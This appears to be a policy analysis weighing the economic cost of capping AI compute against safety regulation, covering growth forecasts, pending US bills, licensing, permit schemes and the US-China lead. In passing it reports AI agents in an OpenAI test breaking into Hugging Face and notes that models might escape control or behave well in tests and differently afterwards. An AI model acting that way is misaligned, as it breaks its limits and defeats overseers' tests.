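According to Cunningham, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 under the model's default settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, says he does not personally expect growth like that in the United States over the next ten years. The model may overstate growth partly because it assumes a benevolent planner who invests whatever is best for society. For 2025 that investment came to about $25 trillion, more than thirty times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. The model also ignores shortages of training data. But it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could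 make growth faster still.

*GATE* lets users cap the largest training runs. Its equations imply that, under such a cap, the list of tasks AI can perform would grow only as far as better algorithms and longer inference allowed. In the model, ten to a hundred times as much inference can replace a tenfold increase in training, but only for a few such steps. Companies could still add digital workers to tasks AI could already perform, but each addition would raise output by less because the remaining human tasks would become the bottleneck. The economic cost of the cap would probably be small at first and grow each year.

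### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a 2025 RAND study by Tobias Sytsma, comes closest to measuring the gap. Sytsma simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI assists people but never works by itself. It makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, and the size of the human workforce still limits growth. In "Agent World", AI agents can also do whole jobs alone, in production and research, and companies can create more of them by buying compute.

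Both worlds follow the same theory of growth, in which researchers produce ideas, ideas raise productivity, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Agent World, the number of agents rises with the stock of compute. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can rise faster than the stock, because cheaper computing encourages companies to run more agents on each chip.

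Nobody knows the right values for many of these inputs, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. One agent could do the work of one to ten people in production and one to twenty in research. Investment in computing hardware ranged from 0.3% to 10% of GDP, and the amount of compute one agent needs varied a thousandfold.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
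|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points at the median. In about 2% of the simulations it grows more slowly, because agents in those runs are inefficient and compute is scarce.

Sytsma's most dramatic result, that Agent World ends up about 3.6 times as large, depends heavily on a few simulations with explosive growth. An economy that grew by 5.8% a year for twenty years would be only about 2.1 times as large as one that grew by 2.0%. At the median growth rates, it would be 1.7 times as large, which better reflects a typical simulation.

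Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound on the benefits. Agent World assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe and that agents can replace any worker perfectly. It also assumes that displaced workers cause no economic or political upheaval and that electricity shortages do not halt expansion. But the bound is not strict, because Sytsma allows AI to change the difficulty of research only slightly. He acknowledges that growth could be much faster if AI made new ideas substantially easier to find.

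In the simulations, the gap between Agent World and Tool World depends most on how much compute each agent needs and what share of GDP goes into computing hardware. A compute limit would act directly on the hardware share. But Agent World usually takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. The gain is marginal when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up more than 90%, growth by 2045 is over 25 percentage points a year faster than in Tool World. A limit in the late 2020s would mostly delay this later period of faster growth.

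To express the whole gap as one sum, Sytsma adds up output through 2045, discounted at 8% a year. Choosing Tool World would then cost between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how risk-averse the decision-maker is. He also estimates that if agents could begin to replicate themselves one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP at the median, with a range from 20% to 380%.

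That last figure probably overstates the economic cost of a year's delay, because the calculation moves the entire path of output forward by a year and so includes ordinary growth. At the median rates, more than 40% of each year's increase would have happened in Tool World too.

### What would a two-year delay cost?

A simpler calculation starts from an economy that grows by 2% a year. Suppose new AI models would raise this to 5.8%, and a limit postpones the change by two years. Afterwards, output relative to the path without a limit is

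(1.02 ÷ 1.058)² ≈ 0.93

The economy is about 7% smaller than it would have been. The next table repeats the calculation for other gains and for a ten-year delay, the length of the proposed hardwired pause.

| Growth lost during the delay | Output after a two-year delay | Output after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points a year (Acemoglu) | 0.1% lower | 0.7% lower |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 3% lower | 14% lower |
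| 2.6 points (RAND median) | 5% lower | 22% lower |
| 3.8 points (RAND average) | 7% lower | 31% lower |

With US GDP at $31 trillion, a 7% loss is about $2.2 trillion a year. In Acemoglu's case, the loss is 0.14% before rounding, or a little over $40 billion a year. The loss recurs every year until the economy catches up. It looks less severe when measured in time, because the economy keeps growing by 2% during the delay and so, in the 7% case, reaches any given size about 16 months late.

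The table applies Acemoglu's and Sytsma's figures to a temporary compute limit, which neither of them modelled. Sytsma's 3.8 points is an average over twenty years, and most of the gains come at the end, so it probably overstates the loss in the first two years. Tool World also differs from a world with a limit because it rules out autonomous agents altogether, while a limit would leave today's early agents in use. An overhang of chips might let developers make up some of the lost progress once the limit ended.

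The table also assumes that existing models would add nothing to growth during the delay. If they supplied half of the 3.8 points, a two-year delay would leave output 3.6% lower instead of 7%.

### How much value do existing models still hold?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about twenty years. This belief is convenient for him because he wants to slow AI down, but the evidence on adoption gives it some support. In late 2025, only 18% of American companies used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite, and those that did used it for few of their tasks.

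Businesses were also slow to exploit earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took roughly thirty years to raise productivity. According to the Goldman Sachs forecast, past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted it. People also need practice. Workers using one particular AI assistant were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three months.

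Under a limit, engineers could still connect models to company records, write better software around them and make inference cheap enough for jobs where AI is now too expensive. A pause might encourage some companies to invest in these improvements, because a new model would no longer make last year's work obsolete.

Scenarios from Korinek and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this could achieve. In their model, the productivity gain is roughly proportional to the product of three things: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of that work people do with AI, and the logarithm of the improvement when they use it. Suppose adoption spreads as each scenario predicts, but the share of tasks and the improvement stay at their mid-2026 values. In the substantial scenario, AI can then affect 14% of tasks instead of 30%, and the log improvement is 0.35 instead of 0.45, so the economy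 keeps (14 ÷ 30) × (0.35 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 36% of the gain. It keeps 70% in the modest scenario and 16% in the extreme one.

These shares are probably too low. The 14% figure covers only tasks for which people already make substantial use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and it gives half weight to cases where Claude only assists. Existing models can surely do more than people have used them for so far. The 2030 task figures come from ratings of what language models could do, some of which assume suitable software around the models, and much of that software does not need a new frontier model. If existing models could eventually do all the tasks in each scenario, the economy would keep 78% of the productivity gain in the substantial scenario and 56% in the extreme one.

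| Share of the 2030 productivity gain kept without better models | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches no new tasks | 70% | 36% | 16% |
| AI reaches every task in the scenario | 100% | 78% | 56% |

The higher estimates rest on optimistic assumptions about existing models. An AI that can draft a contract may still make too many mistakes to handle a negotiation alone, and better software cannot always fix that. Both GATE and the RAND study attribute the largest gains to AI that takes over whole jobs, including research, with little human help. If they are right, today's models could not substitute for the ones that a limit prevents, however long people had to adopt them.

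The yearly cost of a limit would tend to rise the longer it stayed in force. In the first year or two, most companies would still be learning to use the models they already had, and any models the limit prevented would have taken time to spread anyway. Over ten years, the best uses of existing models would gradually run out, while an unrestricted economy might have gone through several more generations of models.

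### Plan A's very fast growth

The AI Futures Project expects Plan A, its own form of slowdown, to produce an economic boom. Rodriguez and Cox report that under the plan, GDP would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments would then limit growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade, issuing a fixed total of compute permits that holders could buy and sell. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend would replace lost wages.

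If this projection is right, Plan A would leave people far richer than they are today, even if unrestricted AI would have made them richer still. But it is no evidence that stricter limits would sacrifice little growth. Plan A's boom depends on expert-level AI, which nobody has built yet, and the MIRI treaty or the hardwired pause would probably prevent companies from building it for a decade or more.

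The growth rate is also far outside historical experience. It is nearly three times the rate that GATE predicts for 2035, and about seven times the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, which was around 12%. If output doubled every year for five years, it would be 32 times as large. Power stations, mines and factories would have to expand at roughly the same pace, and each now takes years to build.

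The projection of 85% is more plausible if AI can replace people in every kind of work. Plan A's AI population doubles once or twice a year. In the RAND study's production function, which treats agents and humans as interchangeable, one doubling of the workforce raises output by 57% even with no new machines or buildings, and two doublings raise it by 146%. The projected 85% lies between these figures. In GATE, by contrast, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others. Korinek and colleagues make a similar assumption, and in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of cognitive work but no physical work, growth reaches only 15%.

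So the projection depends heavily on robots. If AI could design houses but not build them, the supply of construction workers would limit how many were built. Kokotajlo expects that by 2036–37 people will be living in apartment buildings recently built by large numbers of robots. He accepts that social change will be slower because people still think at human speed, but that may also slow planning decisions, court cases and the growth of the trust customers need before they hand important work to a machine.

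Plan A would at least produce better evidence about the cost of restricting compute. If companies could trade compute permits, the permit price would show how much they would pay for a little more compute. That price would leave out benefits and harms to everyone else, but unlike any current forecast, it would come from buyers with money at stake.

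## Would safety regulation cost less?

Suppose a developer plans a $500 million training run, and a new safety law requires it to pay $10 million for audits, raising the cost of the run by 2%. A compute cap set below the size of the run would instead prevent the developer from training the model, so nobody could use it.

Besides audit fees, safety regulation can delay releases, keep smaller firms out of the market and reduce economic output. A compute cap also has these three effects, so a fair cost comparison has to count them for both policies.

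### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate concerns the European Union's AI Act, which places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), written by Andrea Renda and colleagues for the European Commission, estimates the cost for a typical system that takes €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements on data, records, user information, human oversight and accuracy would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost.

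In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, built on the study to predict costs of €31 billion over five years and almost 20% less investment in AI. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, replied that he had misused the 17%. That figure is for a company that doesn't already do anything the law requires, and it applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of the total. If a tenth of all systems cost 17% more, AI as a whole would cost 1.7% more. The Commission's own figures for compliance and verification total 5% to 9% of the price of a high-risk system.

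CEPS had the stronger argument, but the study also found a large fixed cost. A company without a quality management system would have to spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, which matters far more to a start-up than to Google. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites research with a later, lower estimate of compliance costs of up to $35,000 a year per company, excluding certification.

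None of these figures applies well to frontier models, because the cost of an audit does not rise 3,000-fold when the cost of the system does. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP require developers to assess and reduce serious risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" would ban training runs at the same threshold.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As a rough estimate of the cost, a developer that hired 50 people to comply, at $400,000 each per year, would spend $20 million a year, or about 0.03% of OpenAI's reported annual revenue of $70 billion. The extra cost of a new law may be even lower, because the White House has already told frontier developers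 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Delay, entry and output

Delaying a model's release can easily cost a company more than complying with safety rules. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's yearly revenue by a tenth, or $7 billion. Holding it back for 60 days would cost the company about $1.2 billion, more than 100 times the cost of a $10 million audit. Some of that money would go to rivals, so the loss to society could be smaller, but customers would lose 60 days of using the model.

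The output lost to a delay depends on how much new models add to growth. If they add 3.8 percentage points a year (the average gap in RAND's simulations), a 60-day delay to every model would lower US output by about 0.6%, or roughly $190 billion a year. If they add Acemoglu's 0.07 points, the loss would be about $3.5 billion. Either loss is about a twelfth of that from a two-year delay. These estimates assume that the law delays each model once and that developers keep working on the next one during the delay.

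That assumption holds for most testing rules. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on a company's inputs or methods, which slow capability growth, from delays to public release, which do not. Release delays therefore cost less, but they offer no protection while a dangerous model is running inside the company that built it.

Lawmakers try to protect small firms with thresholds. When New York's legislature passed its frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, a technology lobby group said it would "be an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* contrasted this with the sponsors' statement that the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Few start-ups come near that. The burden would fall on a company trying to join the leaders, because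 it would need lawyers and auditors before it had much revenue. A compute cap is harder on such a company, because it couldn't train a competing model however much it spent on compliance.

Small burdens can add up, however. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that regulatory restrictions slowed American growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. The estimate covers many rules across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence of what any one AI law would do.

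| Cost | Safety regulation | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Staff, tests and audits | Tracking and inspection of chips |
| Delay | Usually weeks or months for each model | Years |
| Entry by new firms | Fixed costs once a firm passes the threshold | No new frontier models, whoever builds them |
| Output, if new models add 3.8 points to growth | 0.6% lower after a 60-day delay | 7% lower after a two-year delay |

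### What four American bills would let the government block

Four main bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in December 2026. Two date from July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest proposal. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $190 million a day, so it could afford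 the penalty for some time. The bill also covers only systems offered to outside users and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to check developers' safety practices. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These orders could cover models that a developer uses only internally, as the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could proceed unless the government found an emergency.

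Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse that default. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed too dangerous. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also want civil penalties and would let states pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.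 If AI's time horizon kept doubling every three months, it would grow 64-fold in those 18 months.

| Bill | What the government could block | When | Who checks the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a system already on offer | After a serious incident | Mainly the companies, which report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Development or use of a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private organisations |
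| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Until the regulator approves it | Private organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Release or internal use; growth in capabilities or inputs | Before deployment, or in an emergency | Government evaluators inside companies |

All four are still proposals, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

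### When a licence works like a cap

Licensing AI models costs little if the regulator approves safe ones quickly, but it costs as much as a compute cap if the regulator sets a standard that no developer can meet. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable AI system will behave as intended, so a law that required such proof would halt frontier development even if it set no limit on compute.

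Slow decisions can have the same effect. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency has enough staff to review two models at a time for 60 days each. It can decide about 12 cases a year, so the backlog grows by eight a year. Staffing then caps the number of new models, however safe they are. Developers may each submit more than four models a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

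The effect of understaffing depends on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a separate bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If the review was not finished by then, the company could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through, whereas it would delay safe ones under a strict licence that required approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

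The United States already has an informal version of licensing. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after the Trump administration agreed. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much stricter system that would license companies as well as risky models. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A deadlocked Congress could therefore close a company by failing to act on its charter.

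One clause of the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a compute cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is the most obvious input. The bill contains no cap, but the center could impose one without another vote in Congress. The law's cost would then depend mostly on how officials used that power.

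### A speed limit on AI that improves itself

Amodei's proposals also go beyond testing. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation, to give safety work enough time to keep up. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he outlined a law.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators inside each company would have much the same access as employees. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successor.

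The waiting period is meant to restrain this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before using it in the research, and an expert agency could extend it. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety research.

This limits a company's methods but not its compute. If each generation needed the previous one's help from the start, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The table shows the speed of progress relative to progress without a wait, assuming each generation brings the same improvement.

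| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. The pattern is still useful because the rule slows progress little while humans do most of the work and each generation takes months, and slows it most when AI systems are improving each other quickly. Unlike a fixed cap in FLOP, the rule would not weaken as algorithms became more efficient.

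Enforcement would be harder, though. An inspector can count chips, but would need to look inside a company to learn which model wrote a piece of research code. Developers also update models continually, so the law would need a workable definition of a new model. A company might respond to the law by making each new model a larger improvement over the last.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improves security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, instead argued that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out everyone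 else, and that Amodei had not explained who would restrain the regulator.

Before the second essay, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

### Fixing a quantity or setting a price

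A government that restricts compute directly can cap the amount used or tax each unit. A cap makes the amount of compute certain but leaves the cost uncertain. A tax limits what companies pay to use one more unit, but the government cannot be sure how much they will use. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when each approach is better.

With perfect information, the two would give the same result. But a regulator usually has to choose before it knows how much a reduction will cost. Weitzman compared the expected losses from the resulting mistakes. In his formula,

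advantage of a price = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²)

σ² measures how uncertain the cost is. The slope c shows how quickly the cost of cutting another unit of compute rises as the cuts get deeper, and h shows how quickly the harm from another unit rises as compute grows. If c is larger than h, the result is positive and a price is better. If h is larger, a fixed quantity is better.

If cutting compute costs more than expected, a cap forces companies to cut too much, while a tax lets them pay and cut too little. If harm rises three times as steeply as cost, the size of the cut is off by three times as much under the tax as under the cap, and the resulting loss is nine times as large. If cost rises three times as steeply as harm, the loss is nine times as large under the cap.

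The case for a compute cap is strongest if there is a point beyond which AI suddenly becomes much more dangerous. That point might come when a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, especially if governments could never undo its release. A tax makes more sense for harms that grow steadily, such as pollution from electricity use, because it lets a hospital keep running a valuable model while a company with a trivial use for the same chips stops using them.

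Nobody knows at what level of compute AI would become dangerous. If that level were equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase within the range would carry a quarter of the risk. Expected harm would then rise gradually with compute, even though the actual harm would be sudden, which weakens the argument for one fixed limit.

*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) showed that uncertainty about the costs and benefits of a restriction strengthens the case for a cap over a tax when the two tend to be high together. This may well be true of AI. If models prove more capable than expected, companies will pay more for compute just as its use becomes more dangerous, and a tax set in advance would be too low to hold them back.

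Controlling total compute by tax or permit also might not prevent a single very large run, which may be more dangerous than many small ones that use the same number of FLOP. A rich developer could pay the tax or buy enough permits to go ahead, so a government worried about such a run would need a separate limit on its size.

### A cap-and-trade system for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits like those in Plan A, but to reduce emissions and help smaller companies rather than to slow frontier AI. They would apply the permits only to inference, because they fear that capping all development would be harsh and damage research.

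Each company would receive free allowances based on how much computation it does and an efficiency benchmark. Efficient companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. If a company used 10% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, its allowance would cover about 11% more computation than it was doing before.

In their model, a company chooses the amount of computation x that gives the best balance between performance and cost. Its loss from poor performance is 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly more computation improves the result, and each FLOP costs a. The best choice is

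x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, every FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since a + b is larger than a, the company always uses less computation. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the computation, use falls by about 29%.

The proof is correct but limited. Bornstein and Bedi assume the price b instead of deriving it from supply and demand, and the company's allowance does not appear in the formula for x. A tax of b on each FLOP would reduce use by the same amount, so the theorem is about the effect of a price. If the government issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price and the reduction in use would both fall to zero.

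The total might not stay fixed either. The benchmark method does not limit a company's output, so a company that does more computation can earn a larger allowance later. Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with enough free allowances can end up better off than without the scheme, with other companies paying for the gain. When these payments cancel out, companies as a group are worse off in this model, though the public may still benefit from lower emissions.

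The scheme could speed up frontier AI instead of slowing it. It makes inference more expensive but not training, so companies might move chips from serving customers to building new models. The hardwired pause would do the opposite. The paper also mentions a tool better suited to safety, in which a developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period.

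### Cost per unit of risk

Safety regulation is much cheaper than a cap in most of these comparisons, but a government also needs to know how much risk each would remove. It could compare them by dividing each policy's cost by the number of percentage points the policy takes off the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that a testing law costs $10 billion a year, mostly through delay, and lowers the chance of catastrophe that year by 0.1 percentage points. A compute cap costs $600 billion a year and lowers it by one point. The law then costs $100 billion per point and the cap $600 billion. The law is better value as long as it removes more than a sixtieth as much risk as the cap. But if the tests missed nearly every dangerous model and the law removed only 0.01 points, it would cost $1 trillion per point, more than the cap.

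Even when the law is better value than the cap, it leaves most of the risk in place. Adding the cap might still be worthwhile if the remaining risk is serious enough.

Supporters of strict limits doubt that cheap rules would remove much risk. Amodei believes good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a company could pass every audit and still train a model that nobody can control.

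Testing rules also depend on people noticing the danger in time. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement works only if the agency can keep up with every release. A model might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards, or cause harm inside the company before the tests begin. With a compute cap, inspectors need to know only how large a run is, and they can stop it before the model exists. But if better algorithms make a run below the limit dangerous, the inspectors will have no reason to stop it.

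## Would a country that limits itself fall behind?

An American testing law or compute cap would not bind developers in China. Critics argue that if the United States held back its own companies while Chinese companies carried on, China would take the lead in AI and the income that comes with it. They also argue that the dangerous models would still arrive, a little later and from a rival government.

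The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Amodei, who made the best-known of those calls, accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead.

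Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal, but probably for a different reason. Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI, according to mtslive's *America First*. They might see a slowdown agreed while the United States is ahead as such an injustice.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It measures the gap by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier.

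Any single comparison is imprecise. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is about three points either way, which equals two or three months of progress at the American frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The average is more reliable, and tests of hacking ability give a roughly similar result. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV.

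Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than this gap. The seven-month gap also measures only how far China has trailed so far. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes it from the time China will need to reach today's American level, which depends on its future chips, researchers and methods. A government considering a limit needs the second figure, but nobody can measure it yet.

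### From 16 times the compute to a 13-month lead

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates how far behind China would be without American models to learn from. It starts with work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

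A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. A rough check gives a similar answer. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage is then worth log 16 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.02 years. This assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make a 16-fold one worth 14 to 29 months.

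Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so something must be closing the rest of the gap. The Institute for Progress attributes about 6.5 months to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The article also reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

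The full benefit of following the leaders is probably larger, according to ChinaTalk. A follower can buy older training data at a fraction of the original price and skip methods that the leaders have already found useless. Spies may also steal secrets or whole models.

The 6.5-month figure is the weakest number in the calculation because it comes from a few experiments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress and can improve a model only so far. He cited original Chinese research that American specialists recognise. If he is right that more of the progress is home-grown, an American slowdown would hold China back less than ChinaTalk expects.

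Copying also has a limit, because a company can only copy models that already exist. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that distillation could keep closing the gap with those companies but would make it hard to overtake them.

### How deep a limit, and how long?

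The same figures give a rough idea of how much of their lead American laboratories would lose if they gave up part of their compute, China's compute stayed the same, and copying continued to close half of the remaining lead.

| Compute given up by US laboratories | US advantage in compute | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
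| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Giving up half the compute would shorten the present lead by less than two months. ChinaTalk reaches a similar qualitative conclusion, that restrictions on compute would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

A long halt would be much worse. If American companies stopped training altogether, Chinese companies could catch up to the last American model by copying, but after that they would have to rely on their own compute. That compute puts them 13 months behind, so they would pass the last American model after about 13 months, and a two-year halt would leave them 11 months ahead. This calculation assumes that they would keep their usual pace, which is doubtful because some of their methods come from American research. On the other hand, American engineers with nothing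 to train might move abroad, and a few months could matter far more than they do now if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

A country that capped the size of individual training runs could lose its lead sooner than one that cut its total compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the ceiling in the MIRI treaty. If only the United States adopted that ceiling, American companies could not legally match a run that a Chinese company had already completed, however many chips they owned.

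If the US paused only training, American companies would still have their chips and could try to catch up afterwards. A halt to new data centres would gradually take that option away. If China's compute doubled every year while America's stood still, China would draw level in four years. However, China would struggle to grow that fast on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

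The United States could also offset a limit by making its models harder to copy. If American laboratories gave up half their compute but prevented all copying of their models, their lead would be 9.8 months, longer than it is today. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year at the rate reported in July. They also work less well for programming, because even if a company hides its model's reasoning, customers still see the finished code and the steps the model took. A rival can test the code and train on whatever works.

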